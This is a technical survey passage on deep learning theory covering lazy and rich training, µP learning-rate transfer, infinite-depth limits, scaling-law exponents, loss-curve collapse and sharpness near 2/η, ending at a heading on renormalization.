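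As in the two-weight network, the final weights depend on the initial ones. A component with s = 4 ends with a = b = 2 if the weights start balanced, and with a = 4 and b = 1 if a² − b² starts at 15. The directions that the components use in the hidden layer are also arbitrary. Rotating them all by a matrix R gives W₁ a factor R and W₂ a factor Rᵀ, which cancel in the product W₂W₁. The loss therefore doesn't depend on R, and training leaves R as the random seed set it. Two runs can compute the same function even if the same hidden neuron responds to plants in one run and to a mixture of patterns in the other. The same equations account for both the function, which the runs share, and the rotation, which is specific to each run.

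A narrow hidden layer can make the learned function depend on the random seed. A network with one hidden neuron can learn only one component, normally the strongest, because every other solution is unstable. If two components tie for strongest, the network learns one of them or some mixture, depending on its initial weights. This is an example of symmetry breaking, which also determines a magnet's direction.

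### Lazy and rich training

The order of learning also depends on the initial weights being small. If the same component starts at a = 10 and b = 0, the factor a² + b² is 100 at the beginning and still only 100.3 at the end, when ab = 4. Because this factor is nearly constant, u follows the same equation as in a network without a hidden layer, only faster. The components with s = 4 and s = 1 are both half learned at about 0.007τ, so the loss no longer falls in steps.

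Theorists call training lazy when the weights and internal features barely change, as in this example, and rich when they change substantially. Nam (2024), in *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, solved the case with one input and one output and found that whether training is lazy or rich depends on the sizes of the initial weights, the target and the inputs. Settings that made the linear model's training rich also helped practical networks by removing a delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data.

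The same contrast appears in nonlinear networks, where the scale of the output controls it. Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons,

f(x) = (α/N) Σ cᵢ(x), with cᵢ(x) = aᵢ relu(wᵢ·x).

Here cᵢ is the contribution of neuron i, all weights start at a typical size of 1, and α sets the scale of the output. The initial contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √N and the initial output is about α/√N. Training can push all the contributions in a useful direction at once, and such coordinated changes do not cancel. If each contribution shifts by δ, the output shifts by αδ. To change the output by 1, the neurons therefore need to shift by only

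δ ≈ 1/α.

Two choices of α give the two standard limits of infinite width:

| Factor in front of the sum | α | Initial output | Shift per neuron | Shift at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | √N | about 1 | 1/√N | about 0.01 |
| 1/N | 1 | about 1/√N | about 1 | about 1 |

The factor 1/√N makes training lazy, though it looks like the natural choice because it appears in the central limit theorem and keeps the initial output at a reasonable size. Many tiny shifts in the weights add up to a large change in the output, while each neuron goes on responding to almost the same inputs as before. Because the squares of such small shifts hardly matter, the output is very nearly a linear function of the changes in the weights.

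Theorists can solve this linear problem. Let gᵢ(x) be the list of derivatives of neuron i's contribution with respect to its own weights. For a squared-error loss over training examples xⱼ with targets yⱼ, gradient flow gives

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), with K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ gᵢ(x)·gᵢ(x′).

The function K, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step that raises the output on x′ also raises the output on x. Because K is an average over many independent neurons, it approaches the same value for every seed as N grows. It keeps that value throughout training because the weights barely move.

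With a single training example x₁, the output on any other input x ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + [K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁)](y₁ − f₀(x₁)),

where f₀ is the network's function before training. Suppose the target is 1 and the ratio of kernels is 0.5. A run that starts with f₀(x₁) = 0.2 and f₀(x) = −0.1 ends with f(x) = 0.3. Another seed might give f₀(x₁) = −0.4 and f₀(x) = 0.2, and that run ends with f(x) = 0.9. Both fit the training example perfectly. Lazy theory thus predicts where two runs will disagree, even at infinite width, and traces the disagreement to their initial functions.

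The theory also predicts how well such networks perform on new data. But because their features are fixed, it often overestimates how many examples an ordinary network needs. It may be more accurate for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are nearly linear in their weights during fine-tuning.

With the factor 1/N, each neuron's weights have to change by an amount comparable to their initial size, so the inputs it responds to can change. Several groups worked out this limit for networks with one hidden layer around 2018. Their approach, mean-field theory, replaces the list of neurons with a distribution that gives the share of neurons at each setting of the weights. Neurons affect each other only through their combined output, so at infinite width the distribution changes deterministically. The initial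 function is zero, and the random differences between sets of initial weights average out. If every step uses all the data, two infinitely wide networks whose training runs differ only in their seed compute the same function at every moment.

The formula δ ≈ 1/α does not contain the width N, so a network of moderate width can train in either way. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons was trained to match the output of a network of three. With the output scale α = 0.1, the weights grew a great deal and clustered around the directions of the three neurons. With α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved, so the solution relied on the random directions the network started with. Output scale therefore determines which kind of solution training finds. Width mainly determines how closely a finite network follows the infinite one, since an average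 over N random neurons typically differs from its limit by about 1/√N.

### Learning rates that transfer across width

Deeper networks need a separate rule for each layer that sets how its initial weights and learning rate depend on the network's size. A set of these rules is called a parameterization. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed the maximal update parameterization, or µP. It keeps a network of any width in the rich regime by making every layer's update change the network's activations by an amount that does not depend on width.

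Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, illustrate the problem with a linear network of n hidden neurons, f(x) = Σ vᵢuᵢx. In the standard parameterization, the uᵢ start at a size of about 1, the vᵢ at about 1/√n, and both layers share a learning rate. One step adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ and θvᵢ to each uᵢ, multiplied by the learning rate, where θ depends on the data and the error. Under µP, the vᵢ start smaller, at about 1/n, and learn at a rate of 1/n, while the uᵢ learn at a rate of n. The main changes in f(x) after one step, per unit of x, are:

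| | Standard, rate 1 | Standard, rate 1/n | µP |
|---|---|---|---|
| From updating the output weights v | nθ | θ | θ |
| From updating the input weights u | θ | θ/n | θ |

At a width of 10,000 and a learning rate of 1, the first training step changes the output 10,000 times as much as it should. Dividing the learning rate by the width prevents this but leaves the input weights almost unchanged, so the network becomes lazy. Only µP trains both layers at every width.

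µP is the rule behind the hyperparameter transfer mentioned in the first section. If training at width n approaches a limit as n grows, then the best learning rate should approach a limit too. Yang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers between 256 and 8,192 neurons wide. In the standard parameterization, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold over that range, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results on the widest. Under µP, the same rate was best throughout.

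Their cleanest comparison used a translation model with 40 million weights. For direct tuning, they tried five random settings of the full model. For transfer, they used the same amount of computing to try 64 settings of a model a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation scores were close, at 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for transfer, but the 25th percentile was 33.62 for direct tuning and 35.27 for transfer. Copying settings from the small model without µP made training diverge.

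The best-known test is harder to interpret. The researchers tuned the settings on a model with 40 million weights, then used them to train a version of the language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. Tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run. The new model reached a loss of 1.98, while a rerun with GPT-3's original settings reached 2.03. But the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the new model used more precise arithmetic, so µP may not account for the whole difference.

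Simon and Chan had heard different things from engineers about how much the industry relies on this method. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) collected public evidence in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. Several language models with published recipes used variants of µP. Meta's Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, configuration files suggest that xAI's Grok-2 used µP, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites the work on transfer, which OpenAI staff co-wrote. This evidence supports Simon's account, although it is mostly indirect for the commercial models.

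### Why transfer works as well as it does

Transferring a learning rate from a small model to a large one is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a smaller width than the loss does. The small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but if its loss had settled too, the large model would be unnecessary. The existence of an infinite-width limit does not guarantee that the learning rate settles first, and Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle. They compared the learning rate to a coarse, macroscopic variable and the network's function to a fine detail, but did not explain why the two should behave so differently.

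Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, made the puzzle precise with three quantities:

- aₙ is the difference in loss between the best network of width n and the best infinitely wide one.
- bₙ is the difference between their best learning rates.
- cₙ is the loss that an infinitely wide network gives up by using the learning rate tuned at width n.

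Near its minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic in the learning rate, so cₙ is proportional to bₙ². They call transfer fast if cₙ shrinks faster than aₙ, and show that this is also the condition for transfer to beat direct tuning on a large computing budget. For example, if aₙ and bₙ both shrink as 1/√n, then cₙ shrinks as 1/n. Going from width 100 to width 10,000 then reduces the loss gap aₙ tenfold and the extra loss from not retuning, cₙ, a hundredfold.

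µP does not guarantee this. In one of their experiments, a small nonlinear network learned an artificial task under µP, and the learning rate that was best up to a width of 8,192 became clearly too poor a choice for wider networks. An engineer who had tuned on the narrower networks would have had no warning.

To explain why transfer usually works for language models, Ghosh and colleagues split each training step into a few directions that reduce the loss most and a remainder. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the leading directions produced most of the improvement and did so almost identically at every width. Wider networks gained from the remainder, especially late in training. The leading directions corresponded to easy examples and the remainder to hard ones. These measurements support the explanation, still a conjecture, that the leading directions fix the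 best learning rate early while the remainder keeps improving the loss. With Muon, a newer optimizer, the improvement was spread over many more directions and the separation was less clear.

Proofs exist for simpler cases. Hayou (2025) proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* that the best learning rate of a deep linear network approaches a nonzero constant under μP as width grows. It goes to zero in the standard parameterization and grows without limit in the neural tangent kernel parameterization. The proof does not show that the best learning rate converges sooner than the loss. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) proved in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* that transfer is fast in a linear network with one trainable layer if the number of training steps grows more slowly than √n. They also constructed data for which the best learning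 rate converges at the usual speed but transfer is not fast, because the loss converges quickly too.

These theorems rely on assumptions that differ from practice. Training Sakai and Imaizumi's network is equivalent to fitting a linear model to fixed random features, so it omits the feature learning that µP was designed to preserve. Their condition on training length is also restrictive. At a width of 10,000, √n is only 100, whereas language models train for many thousands of steps. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so transfer may well be fast when it is not met, but the proof does not cover that case.

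Kosson and colleagues raise the more basic problem that µP may work for a different reason than the one its derivation gives. The derivation compares two sums over the C inputs of a neuron. Initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only as √C. An update is built from the inputs themselves, so its contributions align and the sum grows as C. Wide layers therefore need smaller updates relative to their weights, by a factor of 1/√C. When they measured alignment in language models, the ratio of update alignment to weight alignment matched the prediction only briefly at the start of training. It soon fell to about one at every width, partly because practical batches are large compared with the width. From then on, wide and narrow layers needed updates of the same size relative to their weights, which contradicts µP.

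Transfer nevertheless works, and the researchers attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth caused by updates, and the size of an update relative to the weights settles at a value proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. Engineers had already noticed that µP transfers well only with "independent" weight decay, in which the coefficient goes up whenever µP lowers the learning rate. The product then stays the same, which cancels µP's correction later in training. µP still makes updates smaller at the start of training for wide networks, and longer explicit warm-up periods reproduced most of its benefit.

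A successful prediction does not by itself confirm the explanation that came with it. µP correctly implied that engineers could reuse learning rates, and its aim of keeping feature changes equal across widths seems right. But µP derives its rule from this aim using an assumption about alignment that fails for most of training. The rule is also not unique, although Yang and colleagues argued in 2022 that it should be. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) replaced the assumed alignment with measured values and obtained a different rule that transferred somewhat better across width. The paper presents this as a correction to µP rather than a refutation.

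### Chan's change of mind

Work on infinite width led Chan, the LessWrong reviewer from the first section, to soften the verdict on deep learning theory. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan (2026) explained that the earlier impression had come mostly from the neural tangent kernel, which Chan considers beautiful but not a description of how networks learn. Chan had known of µP but remembered it as one brilliant individual's achievement. On rereading, Chan found that it came out of a research tradition. Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain that tracked how signals pass through the layers of a random network, and had extended the mean-field theory of 2018 to deeper networks.

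Chan still had doubts about which features networks learn, and also thought that theorists had yet to explain why large networks generalize and why some architectures work better than others. The doubt about generalization goes back to experiments from 2016 in which networks fitted randomly labelled images perfectly. A network that can fit random labels could also fit the real data in a way that fails on new cases, and Chan thought nothing in the infinite-width literature explains why it doesn't. Mean-field theory determines how features evolve once the data is specified, but its equations are hard to solve for realistic data.

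When asked about safety, Chan agreed with a commenter that µP has little direct relevance, but saw it as evidence that theory can produce something useful. Kosson and colleagues' results weaken that evidence somewhat. µP still works in practice, but their measurements indicate that part of its success comes from weight decay, which engineers had adopted for other reasons.

### Two limits of infinite depth

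Depth raises the same kind of question as width. In a transformer, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, the residual stream:

h(next) = h + L^(−α) F(h),

where L is the number of blocks, F is what a block computes and α now denotes an exponent. Without the factor L^(−α), the total would grow uncontrollably in very deep networks. With α = ½, the random contributions of L untrained blocks add up to a stable size, and the stream moves through the layers like a random walk. With α = 1, the untrained blocks together contribute almost nothing. Training then lines their contributions up, and the stream changes smoothly from layer to layer.

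Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, showed that the choice ½ makes each block lazy. In their simplest example, a block multiplies the stream by two weights, so F(h) = w₂w₁h. For all L blocks together to change the stream by a fixed amount, each must change it by about 1/L, which requires each weight to move by about L^(α−1). Updating both weights also produces a term that contains the product of the two changes. Compared with the main effect, this nonlinear term has a relative size of

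L^(α−1).

With α = 1, each block's departure from its linear approximation matters equally at every depth, but with α = ½ it is about a tenth of the main effect at 100 blocks and vanishes as the network gets deeper. The residual stream as a whole still changes substantially, so a test of whether features move would not detect the lazy training inside the blocks.

Theorists had disagreed about which exponent to use. Yang and others argued in 2023 that no exponent would let learning rates truly transfer across depth, and that ½ worked best in practice. Dey and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate stayed the same across depths with α = 1 but changed with α = ½ and with plain µP. At the most efficient shape, models with 1.5 billion weights (excluding those that encode words) needed 11.8% less computation to reach the same loss with α = 1 than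 with µP. At 179 layers, they needed 34.4% less. The exponent ½ did worse than µP in both cases. The savings are estimated from a curve fitted to three model sizes. The theory also assumes a fixed amount of training data, but the main experiments used more data for larger models.

Simon and colleagues write that the two limits lead transformers to "qualitatively different solutions" and that it is not yet clear which one matters more. Dey and colleagues measured a difference in performance, and their calculation implies a difference in how the blocks compute, but they did not compare the functions or algorithms that the two kinds of transformer learned. The results do show that transformers have more than one infinite-depth limit, so theorists have to specify how the settings change as depth grows before they can say what very deep networks have in common.

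### Finite networks as approximations

All this work relies on an assumption that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. A weather model similarly divides the atmosphere into a grid, and a finer grid approximates the continuous equations more closely but requires more computation. A network's width and depth correspond to the fineness of the grid. On this view, a finite network saves memory, time and computation but generally performs worse than an infinite one.

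They also say that refuting the hypothesis would require showing that finite size brings a general benefit that cannot be obtained in any other way. Finding a small network that beats a large one would not be enough, since the large one might only need a different learning rate or a penalty on large weights. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, and its proponents acknowledge that nobody has yet stated it precisely.

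The available evidence mostly favours wider networks. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-3-style transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 under µP. Wider models did at least as well as narrower ones throughout training, except for a brief period that the researchers, who ran only one seed, attributed to noise. In the standard parameterization, wider networks sometimes did worse because their learning rates were badly scaled.

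A harder problem is that a real network is finite in several ways at once. µP's assumption about alignment holds as width goes to infinity with batch size fixed, but it fails in practice because batches are large compared with the width. An infinitely large network can fit every example in a fixed dataset perfectly, so theories of scaling laws must let the dataset grow too. Even if the hypothesis is true, it may give little guidance until someone works out which quantities should grow together and at what rates.

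It also says little about differences between runs. If an infinitely wide network in the rich regime computes the same function for every seed, then any difference between the functions computed by two finite networks that differ only in their initial weights is an approximation error. Such errors should usually shrink as networks get wider, but they need not when training is unstable, as the magnet in the previous section illustrates. Suppose that two rules fit the data equally well and that the infinite network stays exactly balanced between them. A finite network starts with a slight imbalance, and if training amplifies it, the network will end with one rule or the other. A wider network starts with a smaller imbalance and so takes longer to settle on a rule, but the seed still determines which one. This would not count against the hypothesis, which concerns performance, because both rules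 give the same loss on such data.

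## Regularities in loss curves and curvature

Theorists can also measure real networks first and look for an explanation afterwards. This approach has revealed two of the most precise regularities in deep learning. One is the power law that relates a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Its cause is still in dispute. The other is the plateau in sharpness near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, which theorists can largely explain.

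### The form of a scaling law

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn to predict the next one. A common formula for the loss of a model with p weights after t tokens of training is

L(p, t) = E + A p^(−ν) + B t^(−μ).

The constant E is the loss that remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the excess loss. The exponents ν and μ set how fast this excess falls as the model grows and as it trains on more text, respectively. Halving the last term takes 8 times as much text if μ is 1/3, and about 140 times as much if μ is 0.14.

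Even the measured exponents are uncertain. Liu and Gore (2026) report in *Neural Scaling Universality* that DeepMind's 2022 fit to its Chinchilla models gave μ = 0.28, while a later fit to a reconstruction of the same data gave 0.37. One reason is that nobody can measure the floor directly. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) showed in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving the floor out can cut a fitted exponent by more than half. They also found that the formula above often fits much worse than separate curves for each model size.

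### Exponents from the statistics of text

Most explanations trace the power law to another power law in the data. Suppose the kth most common pattern in a language has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5), and a network learns the most common patterns first. After it has learned K patterns, the rest account for a share of occurrences proportional to K^(−0.5), so learning four times as many patterns halves the remaining loss. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a law of this type for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before. The exponent depends on how unevenly tokens are distributed, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on two text datasets.

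A more ambitious calculation concerns transformers. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, asked how far back in a text a model can usefully look. They measured two properties of the text:

- The correlation between two tokens falls as n^(−b), where n is the distance between them.
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its floor as n^(−g).

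A sample of t tokens contains random noise of about 1/√t, which hides any weaker correlation. The model can therefore use tokens up to a distance at which n^(−b) = 1/√t, or n = t^(1/(2b)). Putting this distance into the second power law gives

excess loss ∝ t^(−g/(2b)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, b = 0.88 and g = 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much training text lets the model use context from 3.7 times as far back and cuts the excess loss by about a third. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the learning curves of small transformers, without fitting any constant in the formula to those curves.

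This is the closest anyone has come to the test that Simon and colleagues consider decisive, but some doubts remain. Counting every long context in a text is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the losses of trained models. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that g is a property of the text. The models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current models can take in more than 100,000. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods with fixed features, including lazy networks.

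### Exponents from the softmax function

The power law might instead come from the network. Language models use the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities, making each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. A token's probability gets close to 1 only when its score is far above the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that needing such large gaps slows training in a predictable way.

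Let k be the typical size of the scores. Once k is large, the model is nearly certain about most inputs, and the loss comes mainly from inputs on which the top two scores almost tie. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/k, so the excess loss is about c/k for some constant c. Gradient flow then gives, up to a constant factor,

dk/dτ = c/k²,

where τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. The solution is k ∝ τ^(1/3), so the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). The data affects c but not the exponent, provided that the correct probabilities are sharply peaked and that near-ties occur.

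Liu and Gore tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. When they let the exponent vary, the fitted values for four of the models were between 0.31 and 0.37. As with µP, this successful prediction did not confirm the original explanation, which was based on the softmax in the output layer. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) found that late in training, the output scores in these models did not grow as predicted, but the scores in some attention heads, the components that select relevant earlier tokens, did. The paper extended the theory to show that a softmax anywhere in the network can produce the same exponent.

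### Whether the exponents depend on the data

Both groups use the term universality class, but they disagree about which details affect the exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues propose that many deep architectures share an exponent on a given dataset and that the exponent changes with the dataset. Liu and Gore propose that the exponents of current language models are the same for a wide range of datasets and architectures, which affect only the constants in front of the power laws. Besides the exponent of 1/3 for training time, they derive loss terms proportional to 1/width and 1/depth. The evidence for these two terms is weaker because the Pythia models cover a narrow range of combinations of width and depth.

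Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments do not fully support either side. The researchers first trained small transformers to predict random walks on a graph of 8,192 points joined at random. The loss followed a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, even though neither the graph nor the walks contained one. They then trained small transformers on real text and on progressively simpler imitations of it. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, which counts against fixed exponents. The exponent for data barely changed, but it stayed near 0.5 instead of 1/3.

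| Basis for the exponent | Value | Extra data or training needed to halve the term |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText, predicted from text statistics | 0.141 | 136 times |
| TinyStories, predicted from text statistics | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Softmax theory | 0.333 | 8 times |
| Chinchilla, later fit | 0.37 | 6.5 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, real and simplified text | about 0.5 | 4 times |

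The theories may disagree less than they appear to, because they concern different quantities. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate what a model can learn from a limited amount of text, however long it trains, while the softmax theory concerns the number and size of training steps. The two are hard to tell apart when a model trains on each text only once, but reusing text would separate them. Liu and Gore therefore expect that further passes over the same data could keep lowering the loss if the data is varied enough. They also suggest that text statistics set the exponent early in training, while predictions are still vague, and that the softmax sets it later.

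The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, may also affect a power law's exponent. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) compared five optimizer variants on a simple model with fixed random features, and the more sophisticated ones gave steeper power laws. They leave open whether this effect carries over to large models. Liu and Gore cite evidence that the optimizer Muon speeds up language model training by a constant factor but leaves the exponent about the same. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), an exponent can also depend on how engineers prepare the data and on whether the network learns features.

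Each of these theories gives an exponent if its assumptions hold. Nobody can yet predict which assumptions a large training run will satisfy, so engineers still have to measure the run's exponents.

### Loss curves that collapse

A scaling law for compute-optimal models gives the loss at the end of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a regularity in the whole curve. They trained each model for its compute-optimal length t*, the length at which no other model size would reach a lower loss with the same computation. They then plotted

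ℓ(x) = [L(p, x t*) − E] / [L(p, t*) − E],

where x is the fraction of training completed. This is the excess loss as a multiple of its final value. For models of different sizes, the normalised curves fell almost exactly on one another, which is called scaling collapse.

The experiments covered transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights, trained to predict either the pixels of small images or the text of chess records, and seven-layer fully connected networks trained on an artificial task. The curves collapsed with a constant learning rate and with several schedules that lowered it to zero, although each schedule had its own curve. Changing the dataset or the architecture also changes the curve, so the shared curve is universal only across model sizes.

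When the learning rate decayed, for up to the last half of training the normalised curves of different models varied less than the excess loss of a single model did from seed to seed. With a constant rate, the two spreads were about equal. The agreement can be this close because each curve is divided by its own run's final loss. A run whose loss is 1% above the average across seeds near the end of training will usually finish about 1% above it too, so the division cancels the difference. Dividing by the average final loss of many seeds would remove this advantage. Decaying the learning rate helps because lower rates add less new noise before the end.

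### Why the curves collapse

The collapse follows from the formula for the loss. Training a model with p weights on t tokens takes computation proportional to pt. If this product is fixed, making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. The first change lowers the size term by ν% of its value, and the second raises the time term by μ% of its value. At the optimum the two changes cancel, so

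ν A p^(−ν) = μ B t^(−μ).

At the end of compute-optimal training, the time term is therefore ν/μ times the size term for every model, and both shrink together as models grow. Earlier in training, at fraction x, the time term is larger by a factor of x^(−μ). Dividing the excess loss at x by its final value cancels the size of the model:

ℓ(x) = (μ + ν x^(−μ)) / (μ + ν).

If both exponents are 0.5, every model's excess loss a quarter of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value. The table shows this for two models, in units where A = B = 1. It also shows what happens if training length grows too fast with model size.

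| Weights p | Training length | Excess loss at x = 0.25 | Final excess loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | p | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | p | 0.0300 | 0.0200 | 1.50 |
| 100 | p^1.2 | 0.226 | 0.163 | 1.39 |
| 10,000 | p^1.2 | 0.0180 | 0.0140 | 1.28 |

Qiu and colleagues saw this failure in the chess models. When they raised the exponent for training length from its optimal value of 1.02 to 1.2, the curves of larger models shifted downwards. The collapse also failed when they replaced µP, the rule for transferring hyperparameters, with one learning rate for all widths. This happened even among small networks with almost identical final losses, so a scaling mistake can show up in the curves before it affects the final loss.

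A decaying learning rate bends the curves away from the sum of power laws, so that sum can't fully explain why they collapse. Qiu and colleagues used a simple model in which gradient noise adds to the loss in proportion to the current learning rate. They found that the ratio of measured noise to excess loss depended on the fraction of training completed but hardly on network size. Changing the schedule therefore rescales the curves in the same way for all network sizes. With one fitted constant, the simple model closely predicted loss curves for several schedules, network sizes and training lengths.

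The collapse does not identify the cause of the power law, because the derivation would be the same whether the exponents came from word frequencies, the softmax function or anything else. The shape of the common curve does depend on the exponents, so it provides another way to measure them, but it does not explain where they come from. With both exponents at 1/3, for example, the ratio at x = 0.25 would be 1.29 instead of 1.5.

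The infinite-width limits of the previous section hold the length of training fixed. The collapse suggests that networks also approach a limit when size and training length grow together, as they do in practice. Qiu and colleagues hope for a deeper theory, comparable to the renormalization group, that would explain both the power law and the collapse.

### Forecasting whole training runs

The normalised curve gives the shape of a loss curve and the scaling law gives its final value, so together they can forecast a whole training run. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *Universal scaling law*, published in November. They left out an initial stretch of training and replaced the floor E in the normalisation with a fitted constant. They used models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion weights to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-weight model to within 0.5% throughout training. The average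 error was 0.16%, compared with 1.06% for the original normalisation.

The method worked with the optimizers AdamW and Muon, with models that handle both text and images, and with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Bu and colleagues extended it from the loss to the overall size of the weights and to scores on tasks such as choosing the right ending for a short passage. These scores are still averages, so two models with the same accuracy may get different questions right.

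The largest test used Microsoft's published data on MAI-Base-2, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion weights. Bu and colleagues fitted the shape of the loss curve to much smaller models and to the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints (saved stages of training). The forecast for the other 92 was off by 0.34% on average and 0.68% at most, although the large model used about 130 times as much computation as the largest of the small ones. This is less impressive because Microsoft's own formula supplied the final loss, so the test mainly concerned the shape of the curve. The formula also puts the floor at 0.70 and the final loss at about 0.80, so an error of 0.3% in the final loss is over 2% of the excess above the floor.

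When Bu and colleagues scaled the learning rate and weight decay in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, the loss curves collapsed even when the starting values were poor. A collapse therefore shows that models of different sizes train consistently, but they could all be training with poor hyperparameters.

### Why sharpness stays near 2/η

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. On the bowl-shaped loss from the first section, gradient descent diverges if the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 200 when η = 0.01. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −0.9, so the oscillation shrinks toward zero. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and the oscillation becomes 117 times as large after fifty steps.

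The curvature of a perfect bowl never changes, so nothing there can stop the growth. The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows how a network can escape this. Its sharpness at any solution is a² + b², which is lowest when the two weights are equal in size. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but a step of finite size changes it. If r = 1 − ab is the current error, one step adds ηbr to a and ηar to b. Multiplying out gives

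new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²).

As long as the steps are not too large, any error, positive or negative, makes the weights more equal. Larger oscillations equalize them faster, and more equal weights mean a flatter solution.

With η = 0.2, the sharpness threshold is 10. A run that starts at a = 3.3 and b = 0.3 is close to a solution with a sharpness of 11, where gradient flow would stop. But gradient descent overshoots by more and more, and the loss climbs from 0.00005 to almost 0.3. By then the weights have become closer in size, and the oscillation starts to shrink. The run ends at about a = 2.96 and b = 0.34, where the sharpness is 8.9.

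Damian and colleagues gave a general account of this self-stabilisation in 2022. Let x be the network's displacement along its sharpest direction and S the sharpness. Expanding the loss to third order shows that the displacement adds a term to the gradient:

½x²∇S.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Because x is squared, swings in either direction have this effect. In most networks, ordinary descent keeps raising the sharpness. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the oscillation grows until it pushes the sharpness back below that value, then the oscillation dies out and the sharpness rises again.

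The threshold depends only on the learning rate. This explains why such different networks share it, and the explanation requires no coarse-graining. The architecture and the data affect how a network reaches the plateau but not the plateau's height.

Cohen and colleagues turned this account into an equation for the path of training in 2025. Averaged over an oscillation, x is zero but x² is not. Writing σ² for the average of x², the smoothed path follows

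dθ/dτ = −∇L − ½σ²∇S.

This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. At the plateau, σ² takes the value that keeps S at 2/η, so it doesn't have to be fitted. Versions of this equation for several optimizers closely matched experiments, as mentioned in the first section. For small-batch training, Simon and colleagues, including Cohen, cite comparable results only in special cases. The equation applies to a single run and starts from its actual weights, but predicting where the run will end requires computing the network's gradients along the whole path.

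### Why sharpness rises

All of this assumes that sharpness rises. The two-weight network partly explains why. If it starts from very small weights and has to learn a component of strength s, its sharpness is about s at the start and 2s at the end. As each weight grows, the output becomes more sensitive to the other, which increases the curvature of the loss. Theorists have proved that sharpness rises in deeper linear networks too.

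Simon and colleagues say that there is still no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks. Theory therefore predicts the height of the plateau, but not how quickly a network will reach it or whether it will get there before training ends.

It is also unclear how the penalty on sharpness affects what a network learns. In the two-weight example, the penalty moved the run from one solution to another that computes the same function. Experiments on larger networks have linked learning rate and batch size to performance on new data, so in those networks the penalty may also change the function.

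## Renormalization applied to neural networks

In physics, power laws that many systems share often come from a fixed point of the renormalization group. Loss curves follow power laws too, so theorists have looked for a similar explanation in neural networks. A few have carried out renormalization calculations for networks, but many more have used the idea as an analogy.

A deep image classifier passes a picture through layers that gradually discard detail about individual pixels. A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, learns to reverse a process that adds noise to a picture, obscuring the finest detail first. Both resemble coarse-graining, but to determine which quantities grow and which fade, a theorist also has to specify what to remove, in what order, and how the removal affects what remains.

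### Averaging over what a network cannot learn

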